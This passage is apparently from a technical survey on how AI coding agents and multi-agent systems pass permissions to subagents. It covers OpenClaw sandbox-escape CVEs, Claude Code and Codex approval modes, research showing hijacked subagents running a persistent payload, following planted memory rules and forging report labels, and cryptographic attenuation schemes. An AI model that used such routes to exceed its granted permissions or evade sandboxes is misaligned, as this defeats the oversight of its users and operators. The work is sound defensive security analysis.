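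The new check covered only one way to start children. OpenClaw can also start them through a second runtime, ACP, which runs directly on the host machine. GitLab's *GHSA-474h-prjg-mmw3* (2026), dated the day after GitHub published its advisory on the original flaw, reported that a sandboxed agent could still start an unsandboxed child this way. Version 2026.3.2 fixed this by preventing sandboxed agents from starting any ACP children. It also rejects any request that requires an ACP child to be sandboxed, presumably because OpenClaw can't sandbox ACP children.

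OpenClaw lets a parent agent set the `sandbox` option to `require`, so that the child starts only if it will have a sandbox. This helps when the parent is working properly, but a hijacked parent would leave the option out, so OpenClaw has to make the check whether or not the parent asks for it.

#### Control over siblings

The next flaw, CVE-2026-32915, affected OpenClaw versions before 2026.3.11 and involved leaf subagents, which do a task without starting other subagents. OpenClaw lets an agent redirect or stop its subagents. According to the security company Mondoo, OpenClaw also let a leaf use these controls, and looked up the parent's subagents instead of the leaf's own. A sandboxed leaf with few tools could therefore give new instructions to a sibling that had more tools.

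Every child might have been within the parent's permissions when this happened. The leaf gained authority by directing programs that already existed, and a ceiling applied when a program is created can't prevent that. The harness also has to limit which agents each child may direct.

#### Limits that ACP children did not inherit

OpenClaw limits how deeply subagents can nest, how many children each can have, which agents each can control and which agents' settings each can use. Before version 2026.4.22, a restricted subagent could escape these limits by starting an ACP child, which didn't inherit them. OSV's *CVE-2026-44997* (2026) rates the flaw as low severity, with a score of 2.3.

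That estimate of the immediate damage is fair, because removing a depth limit doesn't by itself give an agent access to any file. The limit matters more for checking whether the installation is safe, because unlimited cycles of creation make the general safety question undecidable.

| Flaw | How the child started | What OpenClaw failed to limit | Fixed in | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-32048 | Under another agent's settings | Leaving the sandbox | 2026.3.1 | 7.7 from VulnCheck, moderate from GitHub |
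| GHSA-474h-prjg-mmw3 | Through ACP | Leaving the sandbox | 2026.3.2 | 8.0 |
| CVE-2026-32915 | As a leaf subagent | Control over siblings | 2026.3.11 | 9.3 |
| CVE-2026-44997 | Through ACP | Depth, number of children, control and choice of agent | 2026.4.22 | 2.3 |

The 8.0 comes from an older version of CVSS than the other numbers, so small differences between them mean little.

OpenClaw's developers had to add the sandbox rule twice, once for ordinary subagents and once for ACP. ACP then turned out to lack other limits that ordinary subagents already had. This suggests that each route calculated a child's restrictions separately. Calculating them in one place would make them easier to check, and any new route would get the existing limits automatically.

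#### OpenClaw's current rules

OpenClaw still doesn't compare all of a child's permissions with its parent's. According to OpenClaw's *Sub-agent tool policy*, it first applies the tool rules of the child's parent or of the agent whose settings the child uses. It then removes a fixed list of tools from every child, including those for sending messages and scheduling jobs. This is useful, but it doesn't limit a child to its parent's permissions. If `reader` has no browser and the user lets it start children under an agent that has one, the child can apparently use the browser. The main protection against this is the user's list of agents under which `reader` may start children.

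The fixed list has an exception for "visible" sessions, which an agent can create and the user can open and type in like any other conversation. According to OpenClaw's *Sub-agents*, these sessions keep the tools that ordinary subagents lose, including the one for sending messages, but inherit the parent's sandbox and its restrictions on senders and channels. OpenClaw tells agents to create visible sessions only when the user asks for a separate one or needs to return to the work later, but a hijacked agent might ignore this.

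### Claude Code: the parent's approval mode

Claude Code's rules depend mainly on the approval mode of the main conversation. A subagent's definition can include a preferred mode, but Claude Code doesn't always use it.

| Parent's mode | What the mode does | Child's mode |
|---|---|---|
| `default` | Asks before any action that needs approval | The one in its definition, with exceptions |
| `dontAsk` | Refuses any action that would need a prompt | The one in its definition, with exceptions |
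| `plan` | Explores the project and plans, with edits needing approval | `plan` |
| `acceptEdits` | Edits files in the working folder without asking | `acceptEdits` |
| `auto` | Lets a classifier review actions | `auto` |
| `bypassPermissions` | Approves almost everything | `bypassPermissions` |

If a child's definition doesn't set a mode, the child gets its parent's mode. The main exception in the top two rows is that a definition can't set a child to `bypassPermissions`, which Claude Code has enforced since version 2.1.267. Claude Code also applies `auto` only if that mode is available to the child.

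Claude Code's plan mode therefore restricts subagents as OpenCode's should have. If a subagent's definition sets `acceptEdits`, the setting has no effect while the parent is in plan mode. Anthropic explains that this stops an agent from avoiding review of its plan by delegating work to a subagent. Members of agent teams, which are groups of sessions that work together, follow separate rules.

The same care doesn't extend to the top two rows. Suppose the main conversation is in `default` mode and has to ask before each edit. It can start a child that a developer has set to `acceptEdits`, and the child can edit files in the working folder without asking:

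P(parent) = {read files}

P(child) = {read files, edit files}

The gap is wider under `dontAsk`, which Anthropic recommends, with a short list of allowed tools, for a locked-down agent. Starting a subagent needs no approval, so the agent can still do it in this mode. If somebody has defined a subagent that can make edits, an agent allowed only to read and search can use it to make edits that Claude Code would block if the agent tried them itself.

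A child's mode comes from its definition, so the parent can't choose it freely. The definition works like an administrator's grant, which may be deliberate. A developer might let a subagent that updates documentation edit freely while supervising the main conversation closely. But the developer controls only the subagent's standing instructions, and the parent writes its task, so a hijacked parent can have the subagent edit something else. The definition is also a file, often in the project folder, so it has the same problems as other settings files.

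Users can close the gap by forbidding an operation in Claude Code's settings, because such rules apply to the main conversation and all its subagents. They can also forbid particular subagents or remove the tool that starts subagents.

### Making a child stricter than its parent

A permissive parent mode also overrides a stricter mode set for the child. If a developer defines a code reviewer in `plan` mode but runs the main conversation in `bypassPermissions` to avoid prompts, the reviewer runs in `bypassPermissions` too. This respects the ceiling, since the parent could do the same things, but it defeats the developer's attempt to apply least privilege. Anthropic warns that inheriting this mode gives a subagent full access to the system, even though the subagent may have different instructions and behave less cautiously than the main agent.

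To restrict the reviewer, the developer has to limit its tools. A subagent's definition can list the tools it may use or the ones to remove. Anthropic's example of a code reviewer has no editing tools but can still change files through its shell. A developer who wants to allow only some shell commands needs a hook that checks each command first. In Anthropic's example of a database subagent, a script blocks every query that would write data.

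Other settings can widen a child's tools unexpectedly. If a definition gives the subagent a folder for long-term notes, Claude Code enables the subagent's reading, writing and editing tools so that it can maintain them. A developer can also let the main agent start only certain types of subagent, such as `worker` and `researcher`. But if `worker` may start subagents too, Claude Code ignores any such list in `worker`'s definition, so the list can't limit which types `worker` starts.

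#### Tool servers the parent lacks

A definition can also break the ceiling by connecting a subagent to tool servers that the main conversation doesn't have. Anthropic suggests this as a way to keep a server's tool descriptions from taking up space in the main conversation.

Suppose a project defines a `notifier` subagent with a mail server attached, and the main agent has no way to send mail. A hijacked main agent could then mail out private files through `notifier`, like the parent in the earlier project folder example. The approval rules still apply to the subagent, so the user may get a prompt in `default` mode, but in `bypassPermissions` mode the message would normally go out without one.

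Claude Code limits where these definitions can come from. As of version 2.1.238, it connects a server defined in a project's subagent file only after the user trusts that folder. Subagents from plugins, which are packages of extensions that users install, can't add tool servers, hooks or an approval mode through their definitions. A company can also use its managed settings to restrict tool servers for every subagent. These checks protect users from definitions that strangers wrote, but they don't compare the child's permissions with the parent's.

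### A documented cap that did not apply

In 2026, Claude Code gained dynamic workflows, another feature that starts subagents. According to its documentation, these subagents always ran in `acceptEdits` mode, whatever the mode of the user's session. But when the security company PromptArmor tested version 2.1.168, the subagents used the session's mode, including `auto` and `bypassPermissions`. PromptArmor published this finding in *Claude Dynamic Workflows Inaccurate Permissions Docs* shortly before the feature became the default on 8 June.

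The children still had no more permission than their parent, so the usual ceiling held. The lower one in the documentation didn't exist:

Promised: P(child) ⊆ P(`acceptEdits`)

Found: P(child) ⊆ P(session)

This matters most to someone who runs the main conversation in `bypassPermissions` and watches it, expecting workflow subagents to ask before they run commands. PromptArmor pointed out that the subagents could run untrusted commands, contact outside machines and edit protected files without asking. Companies could turn workflows off in managed settings.

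PromptArmor sells a service that monitors AI products for changes like this, so it has a reason to publicise them, but the finding is easy to check by running a workflow. It also shows why a permission ceiling described in a manual is worth testing, since a child with more permission than promised causes no visible problem until it uses the extra permission.

### Codex

In OpenAI's coding agent Codex, child agents also inherit permissions by default. According to OpenAI's *Subagents*, a child gets the current sandbox policy, along with any changes the user has made during the session. If the user relaxes the permissions mid-session, children started afterwards get the relaxed permissions, even if their own definitions specify something else.

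That includes `--yolo`, which turns off the normal approvals and sandbox, so a reviewer defined as read-only would lose that protection in a session running with `--yolo`. Claude Code's reviewer has the same problem under a permissive parent. The likely reason is convenience, since a user who has turned off approval prompts won't want them back from each child agent.

When the user hasn't made such changes, a definition can set its own sandbox. OpenAI suggests read-only mode for subagents that explore or review code. But a definition can contain almost anything an ordinary Codex configuration can, and OpenAI doesn't say that the subagent's sandbox must be at least as strict as the parent's. In one of OpenAI's examples, a subagent for debugging web pages may write to the project folder and has its own tool server for controlling a browser. Whether this subagent has more permissions than its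 parent depends on how the user has set up the main session.

By default, the main agent in Codex can start subagents, but those subagents can't start their own. Claude Code allows three layers of subagents, and users of either product can change the limit. A one-layer limit makes an installation much easier to audit, because the auditor needs to examine only the subagents that the main agent can start. OpenAI gives different reasons for the limit, mainly that repeated delegation uses more tokens and makes costs harder to predict. Codex also starts subagents only when the user explicitly asks for them.

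If a child needs a new approval and nobody is there to give it, the action fails and Codex reports the error to the parent. That is the right default for an unattended agent, though it may leave a task half finished.

### Testing inheritance in three coding agents

Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Ring-0 by Default*, tested whether subagents could do something their parents couldn't. They used recent versions of Claude Code, Codex and Google's Gemini CLI, all connected to the same OpenAI model. They tried each tool in a default mode, a mode that accepts edits and a mode that bypasses permissions, and checked whether an agent could write a file outside the project folder.

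In all 45 runs, a child could do so exactly when its parent could. This is better than OpenCode's Plan mode or the early versions of OpenClaw. But the test covered only one operation, with five runs for each of the nine combinations, and it didn't include the special definitions that let a Claude Code child edit more freely or use extra tool servers.

Li and colleagues treat the result as a weakness because the child agents inherited their parent's authority instead of getting less. If the parent could write outside the project, its children could too, even if they didn't need to.

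### Why inheriting everything isn't enough

A child that inherits all its parent's permissions satisfies the ceiling automatically:

P(child) = P(parent), so P(child) ⊆ P(parent)

Least privilege has a different test. Write N for the permissions that the child's task needs. The child should then satisfy both limits:

P(child) ⊆ P(parent) ∩ N

The difference is large when a parent coordinates many kinds of work. The parent may need a shell, a browser and access to mail, while one of its children needs only to read a web page. If that child inherits all of the parent's permissions, an attacker who takes it over through a hostile page can use the shell and the mail too. Leaving the riskiest reading to an agent with few permissions would make the user somewhat safer, but full inheritance prevents this.

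Cai and colleagues examined the problem in OpenClaw and two other open-source agents, Hermes and Agent Zero. They proposed three rules for a safe system. A child should use only the tools its role requires, see only the memory its parent chose to pass on, and stop only its own children. (The main agent may stop anyone.) They then looked for violations, and found four kinds:

| Violation | What went wrong in OpenClaw |
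|---|---|
| No limit on tools | A child could use a shell that its task didn't need |
| Unrestricted memory | A child followed a rule that the user had given only to its parent |
| Outdated memory | Parent and child acted on different versions of the same information |
| Stopping a sibling | A child stopped another child's work when asked |

In the test of tools, the researchers used a file called `payload.mp3` that contained a program instead of music. They started a subagent with an unrelated prompt, then asked it to make the file executable, run it and add it to the list of programs that start when the user logs in. OpenClaw didn't block any of these steps, and the program ran again after the computer restarted. The researchers had turned on command-line access for the test, so the result doesn't apply to every OpenClaw installation. The main agent could also have run the file, so limiting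 the subagent to the main agent's permissions didn't help.

In the sibling test, one subagent reported the price of Bitcoin every half hour and a second updated it every ten seconds. When the researchers told the first subagent to stop the second, it did. They used version 3.13, which appears to be the March release that followed OpenClaw's fix for leaf subagents. That fix may not have covered the first subagent, because it was longer-lived and kept its own conversation.

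All four attacks also worked with five other language models, from MiniMax, Meta, Alibaba, DeepSeek and OpenAI. Cai and colleagues conclude that the fault lies in the framework and that changing the model won't fix it. This is convincing for permissions, because a model can't use a tool that the harness withholds. But they don't give success rates, so it's unclear whether the attacks succeed more often with some models than with others.

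Hermes and Agent Zero did somewhat better. Neither had long-lived subagents, so the sibling attack didn't apply, and their subagents started with a role-specific prompt instead of a full copy of the parent's memory. They still didn't match tools to roles. Hermes asks the user before running certain dangerous commands, which makes an attack harder but doesn't stop it if the user approves. Cai and colleagues attribute most of the improvement to missing features rather than deliberate security design, so it may not last as the two products add features.

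#### A register of what each child may do

Cai and colleagues propose a central register of permissions. When an agent starts a child, the harness adds an entry listing the tools the child's role requires. The parent can't grant anything it lacks, and nobody can change the entry afterwards. The harness checks every tool call against this entry. A subagent that tells jokes would have no entry for a shell, so `payload.mp3` would never run.

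This proposal combines the ceiling with a limit based on the task, which full inheritance lacks. The register is hard to fill in, though. If the parent chooses the role, a hijacked parent can choose the broadest role whose tools it holds. A person could write the list of roles and tools in advance, as Claude Code's users can do with subagent definitions, but they would have to predict what each role needs. OpenBSD's developers faced a similar problem with a mail reader that starts a text editor. A child with too few tools fails partway through its task and can't get more later, so the parent has to start a new child or do the work itself.

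Cai and colleagues suggest that stopping a sibling is harder to control because the decision came from the subagent's reasoning and not from a separate tool call. But a language model can stop a process only through software that the harness runs for it. In practice, this is hard to control because there may be several ways to stop one, and a shell command could get past a check on the official way.

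Simple inheritance needs no list of roles, children rarely fail for lack of a tool, and a child can do only what its parent could have done itself. It may be a reasonable choice for short tasks on trusted files, but it is much weaker for a child that reads web pages or messages from strangers, because that child is more likely than its parent to encounter planted text.

### How much the child should remember

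Another problem with full memory inheritance is that subagents receive the parent's stored instructions. Cai and colleagues told OpenClaw's main agent to read a certain file whenever a message contained the word "popcorn". They then started a subagent to tell jokes about history and didn't mention the file. When they sent the subagent a message containing "popcorn", it read out the file's latest contents. If a malicious document had planted the rule, every subagent that copied the parent's memory would have received it.

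Removing the rule from the parent afterwards wouldn't remove it from those children, which keep the copy they started with. Cai and colleagues suggest keeping a shared log where a parent can cancel earlier information, and having children check it before they act. In their demonstration of outdated memory, the main agent read the word "SAFE" in a file and recorded that it had checked it, while a subagent changed the word to "COMPROMISED". This problem is less specific to agents, since it can happen with any two programs that share a file without a lock.

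The obvious remedy is to pass less information to the subagent. OpenClaw's ordinary subagents now start without the parent's conversation unless the parent asks to copy it, according to OpenClaw's *Sub-agent tool reference*. Subagents attached to a chat thread still copy it by default. Most Claude Code subagents also start with only the task, their own instructions and the project's standing instructions.

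Claude Code has an exception called a fork, which inherits its parent's entire conversation and exact set of tools. When a task needs the same background, a fork costs less than a fresh subagent because the model provider can reuse its work on the parent's conversation. This creates a financial reason to use a fork even where a subagent with less access would be safer. By default, Claude can start forks on its own, but a fork can't start another fork.

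An agent can also cause harm by passing on too little of the user's instructions. *MasDrift* (2026), a set of tests for groups of agents, examines what it calls authorization drift, in which a user's restriction weakens or disappears before it reaches the agent that acts. The tests involve no attacker. Suppose a user asks for a draft reply to a customer and says not to send it. The main agent tells a subagent to "handle the reply", and the subagent sends it. If both agents have permission to send mail, the subagent stays within the privilege ceiling and every permission check is correct.

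The parent's full conversation would have included the user's restriction, along with any planted text. A short task description leaves out the planted text, but it also leaves out the restriction unless the parent repeats it. Anthropic advises users to repeat important rules when they delegate to subagents that don't load the project's instructions. For something as serious as sending mail, withholding the tool from the subagent is safer, because that works even if the parent fails to pass on the restriction or the subagent fails to retain it.

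### Reports that influence the parent

A child can also affect its parent through the report it returns. If a subagent with few permissions reads a hostile web page, the page may cause it to put instructions in its report. If the parent follows them, it becomes a confused deputy for its child. The ceiling doesn't prevent this, and it guarantees that the parent has at least as many permissions to misuse as the child.

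Harnesses are designed to make clear who wrote a subagent's report. Claude Code puts the report under a heading stating that any instructions or claims of approval in it do not carry the user's authority. It also alters text that imitates the harness's own messages. In `auto` mode, the classifier reviews a subagent's work and report before the parent receives the report.

Li and colleagues tested these labels by having a child write a false one in its report that named a different sender. Claude Code and Gemini CLI changed the format so the false label couldn't pass as a real one. Codex inserted the report unchanged beneath a plain-text label, so the false label was impossible to tell apart from the real one. The researchers didn't test whether the false label changed what the parent did.

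Even a correct label only informs the parent's model, which may still follow the instructions. Anthropic notes that any resulting action still has to pass the session's permission checks and sandbox, but those checks stop very little if the parent is in `bypassPermissions` mode.

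## Credentials that can only be narrowed as they are passed on

A harness can compare a child's permissions with its parent's because it runs both agents and keeps a record of each. That doesn't work if the child runs on somebody else's system. For example, a company's travel agent might pass a booking to an airline's agent, which passes the payment to a bank's agent. The bank can't look up the company's records. It sees only the credential, which is the data sent with the request to prove that the sender may make it. If the credential contains the ceiling, the bank can enforce it without those records.

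Current protocols don't provide this kind of credential by default. A2A, which Google announced in 2025, lets agents from different organisations pass tasks to each other. *A2ABreak* (2026), a security analysis of the protocol, found that A2A doesn't reveal who started a chain of delegation or which agents are in it. A hijacked agent in the middle can therefore keep a credential it forwards and later use it for something else.

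### Macaroons

Websites usually recognise a signed-in user by a cookie, a piece of data that the browser sends with each request. In *Macaroons*, Birgisson, Politz and colleagues (2014) objected that cookies are easy to steal and carry broad authority. They proposed replacing them with macaroons, which a holder can restrict before passing on. A macaroon includes a list of caveats, which are conditions that a request must meet before the service accepts it.

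The protection comes from a function called HMAC, which combines a secret key and a text to produce a short tag. Anyone with the key can compute the tag, but recovering the key from the tag isn't feasible. A macaroon uses each tag as the key for the next one.

Suppose a storage service with a secret key K gives a planner a macaroon for a project folder. The macaroon then passes from the planner to a researcher, a summariser and a formatter, and each agent adds a caveat before handing it on:

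T₀ = HMAC(K, "project folder")

T₁ = HMAC(T₀, "read only")

T₂ = HMAC(T₁, "only budget.txt")

T₃ = HMAC(T₂, "before 18:00")

| Holder | Caveats | Tag | What the service accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | None | T₀ | Any operation in the folder |
| Researcher | Read only | T₁ | Reading any file in the folder |
| Summariser | Read only, only budget.txt | T₂ | Reading budget.txt |
| Formatter | Read only, only budget.txt, before 18:00 | T₃ | Reading budget.txt until 18:00 |

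Each agent passes on the text and the newest tag, but not the earlier tags. When the formatter makes a request, the service recomputes the tags from K and compares the last one with T₃. It then checks every caveat.

If the formatter deletes the 18:00 caveat, it has to supply T₂, which it never received and can't work out from T₃. Changing 18:00 to 23:00 also requires T₂, because the new text needs a new tag. Adding a line such as "writing allowed" doesn't help, since the service treats every line as a further condition. The accepted requests can only shrink:

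accepted(Tᵢ₊₁) = accepted(Tᵢ) ∩ {requests that meet the new caveat}

So the ceiling holds without anyone comparing two lists of permissions. An agent can also narrow a macaroon without contacting the service. Birgisson and colleagues reported that macaroons are as efficient and as easy to deploy as cookies.

But macaroons don't require a parent to add a caveat. A careless or hijacked summariser could give the formatter T₂ with all the access it grants. Macaroons guarantee only that a child gets no more access than its parent had, which is weaker than least privilege.

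Only a service that has K can check a macaroon, and any service that has K can also create one. This works for one storage service but is awkward for a chain that crosses several companies. Public-key signatures avoid the problem because a recipient can check a signature without being able to create one.

### Versions for AI agents

*AIP* (2026) describes a token that combines an agent's identity, its permissions and a record of how it got them. Each agent can append to the token but can't remove anything. A chained token grows by 340 to 380 bytes with each delegation, so ten delegations add less than 4 kilobytes. The system rejected all 600 attacks in a test. Only the chained form caught agents that delegated more times than allowed or tried to avoid the audit record. The tests compared AIP with plain tokens and with no authentication, so it isn't clear how much it improves on a well-configured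 current system.

AIP's tokens contain rules in Datalog, a logic language, and every recipient has to evaluate them. *InterSAGE* (2026) instead signs a set of permissions when it issues an agent's credential, and each later narrowing intersects that set with another. This is easier to check, but it can't express some conditions that rules can, such as a price limit that depends on the destination.

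The recipient has to check every link in the chain, whatever the credential's format. A draft standard, IETF's *Agent Delegation Profile* (2026), gives each link a scope, a set of limits, an expiry time and a signature that ties it to the previous link. If the recipient checks only the last link, an agent in the middle of the chain can widen the scope and still produce a valid signature.

*Authorization Propagation in Agent2Agent Systems* (2026) describes an experiment with a prototype for A2A. A test that widened the scope showed that no rule required each delegation to narrow it. A signature shows who made a delegation, but not whether they had the permission they passed on. The experiment also showed that shared HMAC keys are limited, because recipients have to trust every intermediary that holds one.

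*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes the general approach as a design intuition shared by a few early sources, but not yet a consensus. Those sources agree on recording the chain of delegation, narrowing permissions at each step and tying them to a task.

### The theorem "Delegation cannot amplify"

Wei and Xiong give the most complete statement of what narrowing means. Their grants list effects, such as "send the summary to Alice", instead of tools, such as "send mail". Write g for a parent's grant and h for its child's. Then h is an attenuation of g, written h ≤ g, if all four of these hold:

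1. **Effects:** C(h) ⊆ C(g). The child may cause only effects that the parent may cause.
2. **Obligations:** O(g) ⊆ O(h). The child keeps every obligation, such as getting a manager's approval first.
3. **Sources:** X(g) ⊆ X(h). The child keeps every rule about which sources may settle a detail, such as which directory may supply an email address.
4. **Validity:** V(h) ⇒ V(g). Whenever the child's grant is valid, the parent's conditions hold too, so the child's can expire earlier but not later.

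The second and third conditions run the other way from the first because a narrower grant has fewer effects and more restrictions.

In Wei and Xiong's example, a user asks an assistant to prepare an expense summary and send it to the user's manager. The assistant's grant requires approval before sending, lasts 24 hours, works only on the user's device and allows one delegation. The assistant asks another agent to review the summary. That agent's grant lets it read the summary and keeps the approval requirement, but doesn't let it send anything.

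The theorem applies to a chain of delegations that starts from a grant g₀. Suppose every delegation is an attenuation, and an enforcement point (software that checks requests before they take effect) verifies each credential. Then every grant in the chain is ≤ g₀, and no permitted action has an effect outside C(g₀).

The proof is by induction. The original grant satisfies g₀ ≤ g₀. Suppose the grant after n delegations satisfies gₙ ≤ g₀. The next delegation gives gₙ₊₁ ≤ gₙ, and because all four conditions are transitive, gₙ₊₁ ≤ g₀. An enforcement point allows only effects in the grant it receives, all of which are in C(g₀).

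This is as easy as the proof for Dennis and Van Horn's creation rule, and again the assumptions do most of the work:

- The credential has to contain the actual conditions, not just a name such as "mail access".
- Every action has to pass an enforcement point that can evaluate those conditions.
- Nobody can forge a grant or a description of what a tool does.
- Those descriptions have to be complete. If a mail tool secretly copies each message to its maker, the check passes and the copy still goes out.

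The theorem covers only grants that descend from g₀. A child may also hold a credential from another source, and later sharing of that kind made Sandhu's safety question difficult.

Wei and Xiong point to cA2A, Poddar, Fulkerson and Siddique's extension of A2A, as evidence that credentials that can only be narrowed are practical. Its designers checked attenuation over 5,400 generated chains of delegation. The system rejected credentials replayed within a chain or spliced in from another, and took about 0.22 milliseconds to verify each hop. AIP added 2.35 milliseconds in a deployment with a language model, less than a thousandth of the total time.

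Speed is therefore a weak objection. But tests on generated chains show only whether the checker works, and Wei and Xiong think a shared vocabulary for permissions is what is missing, not the cryptography.

*Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (Bhardwaj, 2026) states a related theorem for skills, which are extensions that users install in an agent. In a suitable environment, a skill can't gain authority beyond what follows from the capabilities it declares. The skill's author writes that declaration, so the ceiling helps only if someone rejects skills whose declarations are too broad. In early 2026, OpenClaw's marketplace didn't require a declaration.

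### Spending limits

A subset rule isn't enough for anything that agents use up. Suppose a parent has 100 units to spend and gives each of three children a limit of 100. No child exceeds its parent, but together they can spend 300. The limits have to fit within what the parent has left:

b₁ + b₂ + b₃ ≤ 100 − (amount already spent or set aside)

If the parent has spent 10 units, for example, it can give each child 30 and keep nothing for itself.

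A macaroon can't enforce a limit on total spending across copies on its own. Its holder can make three copies and add "spend at most 100" to each without contacting anyone, and all three are valid. This is convenient, but it means another party has to track the total spent.

Wei and Xiong use a ledger shared by all the agents on a task. An agent reserves money before it spends any, and the ledger maintains

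reserved + spent ≤ B

where B is the task's budget. With a budget of 100, one child might reserve 60. If a second then asks for 50, the ledger refuses, but it can still give a third child 40. The ledger checks the balance and makes the reservation in one indivisible step, so two children can't both claim the last 40 units. If two agents each try to book the one flight that the user wants, only the first gets a reservation.

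If a payment request times out, the agent can't tell whether the payment went through. It retries with the same reference number so that the seller can recognise a duplicate. The ledger counts the money as spent until someone finds out what happened.

A fixed split is simpler but can waste money. A child with 30 units fails at a task that costs 35, even if its sibling has 25 to spare. The ledger avoids this, but every agent must be able to reach it, and Wei and Xiong require spending to stop when agents can't reach it.

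A budget for each task also doesn't limit a user's total spending, because someone who splits a goal into n tasks gets n budgets. Wei and Xiong propose a further limit that covers everything an agent does for one user. In their proposed test, an attacker splits a purchase into tasks of $5 each against a total budget of $50, and the system should refuse the eleventh task.

### What agent frameworks leave out

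In *Delegation Without Trust*, Dantuluri and Sundi (2026) asked what happens if an attacker completely controls a model's output. They compared three frameworks for building agents (LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen) with the authorization rules of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to tool servers. The table shows their findings for the default settings.

| Requirement | LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen | MCP |
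|---|---|---|
| Each delegation traces back to a person's grant | No | Partly |
| Delegation can only narrow permissions | No | No |
| A stolen credential is useless to anyone else | No | Partly |
| Credentials expire quickly | No | Yes |
| Keys change automatically | No | Partly |
| Revocation takes effect promptly | No | Partly |
| A tamper-evident log records every privileged action | No | No |
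| Software outside the model makes the decision | No | Partly |

The evidence varies by row and system. Dantuluri and Sundi ran a scripted agent in LangGraph, inspected the code of CrewAI and AutoGen, and read MCP's specification. A separate table of standards in the paper rates MCP differently on key changes, revocation and logging, so those three cells are less certain. Both tables list MCP as having no rule for narrowing permissions.

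None of the three frameworks is presented as an authorization system, and the comparison shows how much they leave to developers, who can add their own checks. Dantuluri and Sundi also found that no existing standard meets all eight requirements. Macaroons, for example, support narrowing but not automatic key changes.

They then built a broker, a program of about 160 lines that issues a new, narrower credential at each delegation and checks every tool call. It stopped 11 attacks on its own design and rejected all 200,000 forged tokens. In 2,000 simulated delegations, a hijacked subagent could perform an average of 1.5 actions, compared with all 8,100 when agents shared one broad credential.

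The last comparison is less impressive than it looks because the broad credential covered every action by design, while the broker limited each subagent to its assigned task. The simulation therefore mainly confirms that the code follows the rule. An attacker who could impersonate the right agent could still use a stolen token, as Dantuluri and Sundi acknowledge. Both work for VotalAI, which sells a product based on the same principles.

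### Misleading a child within its ceiling

Narrow credentials limit what a hijacked child can do, but the attacker can still use whatever permissions remain. Dantuluri and Sundi report that their broker blocks confused deputies, but it can do so only when the misuse falls outside the delegated task. A child can cause harm without exceeding any limit, as Alice's mail program did when it sent out a private file using only her permissions.

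Wei and Xiong respond by making grants specific enough to leave little room for misuse. In the expense example, one receipt contains "also copy finance-bob". The grant allows the assistant to send the summary only to Alice, so the mail system refuses to send it to Bob even if the model tries. If the user had approved both recipients in advance, the planted text could have led the assistant to send the summary to Bob. Hostile text can also make an agent repeat a permitted action or stop before the task is done.

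An agent that works for several people at once is harder to protect. It might hold one credential for each of two customers and use the second customer's while working for the first. Gallo points out that binding each credential to its rightful holder doesn't prevent this, because the agent is the rightful holder of both. The enforcement point would also have to check which request led to the action.

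### Comparing scopes

Every version of the ceiling depends on being able to tell whether one permission falls within another. Wei and Xiong follow a policy as it passes between systems. The user's instruction is "send this summary to Alice", the credential grants permission to send mail, and the mail service checks only that the credential is valid. Each system performs its own check correctly, but none enforces the restriction to Alice.

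When two systems use different terms, one system's permissions need translating before anyone can compare them. Gallo writes the rule as

Cᵢ₊₁ ⊆ T(Cᵢ)

where T translates permissions into the next system's terms. If T turns "edit this calendar entry" into "edit the calendar", a child can edit the whole calendar and still satisfy the formula. Gallo counts this as a mistake in the policy and not a failure of the rule, which is fair but won't comfort the calendar's owner.

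Even within one system, the comparison can need extra rules. In the expense example, the reviewing agent is allowed to read the summary, while the assistant's grant, as Wei and Xiong describe it, covers reading the receipts and sending the summary to Alice. A checker would need a rule that permission to read the receipts includes permission to read a summary of them.

One proposal is for messages to carry the relevant restrictions in a standard, signed form, so that a recipient can detect a missing one. Neither MCP nor A2A currently has fields for this. Until they do, the cautious choice is for the recipient to reject any permission it can't interpret, although this will sometimes block legitimate work.

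### Revocation that arrives late

A credential that a recipient can check without contacting anyone stays valid until it expires, whatever happens after it is issued. *Agent-ZTA* (Khan and Syed, 2026) describes a user who delegates to agent A, which delegates to B, which delegates to C. An attacker then takes over A. The credentials of B and C are still valid and within their limits, so C can keep acting on instructions that may have come from the attacker.

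Khan and Syed separate the permissions that an agent received, D, from those it may use at time t:

E(t) ⊆ D

A warning about A shrinks E(t) for the agents below A in that chain but doesn't affect unrelated chains. A warning about C can also lead the system to re-examine A's and B's work on the same task. If the enforcement point can't get current information about a relevant agent, it denies the request.

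This rule is sensible for payments, but a fault in the monitoring system could then stop every agent that depends on it. The proposal also assumes that something else detects the takeover, and Khan and Syed support it with worked examples instead of measurements.

Short expiry times are an easier remedy. If C's credential lasts five minutes, even an attacker who never triggers a warning loses access when it expires, unless the issuer renews it automatically. Long tasks, however, need frequent renewals. Neither remedy can recall an email that C has already sent, so Wei and Xiong would require fresh human approval for irreversible actions.

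### Tasks that need more than the parent holds

Some child programs, like the password program, need permissions that their parents shouldn't have. If an agent that coordinates office work needs an invoice paid, the finance department can issue a new grant directly to a payment agent, so the coordinating agent never holds it.

The coordinating agent may still choose which invoice to submit. A grant to pay one approved invoice gives it much less authority than a grant to pay any invoice up to $10,000.

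An agent can also avoid the ceiling by launching another agent through a deployment platform, much as a user can start a Kubernetes pod under a more powerful account. Suppose a maintenance agent isn't allowed to read customer data but can configure and launch a new agent with a role that is. The platform gives the new agent a credential that isn't derived from the maintenance agent's. This credential starts a new chain, and every check on that chain succeeds.

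Who could prevent this depends on who controls the platform. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a framework prepared for the Australian government, distinguish three settings by how much common governance the agents share:

| Setting | What could stop the more powerful agent |
|---|---|
| One organisation governs every agent | The organisation can make its platform apply the ceiling |
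| Several organisations follow agreed rules | The rules have to require each platform to respect credentials from the others |
| Agents meet on the open internet | No central authority can require a platform to check |

The three settings come from the framework, and the right-hand column applies them to the maintenance agent. Reid and colleagues' main conclusion is that an organisation is less able to use the available controls in each successive setting. They also list failures that concern safety researchers, including agents that replicate or gain collective capabilities nobody approved.

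Within one organisation, the platform can enforce the ceiling by requiring the maintenance agent's credential with every launch request and checking the new agent's permissions against it.

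## Asking a person before new permissions take effect

If a platform finds that a new agent would have more permissions than the agent launching it, it can refuse the launch or ask a person. Asking leaves room for useful exceptions, such as a payment agent that may pay one invoice when its parent may pay none. If A is the set of extra permissions that the person approves, the ceiling becomes

P(child) ⊆ P(parent) ∪ A

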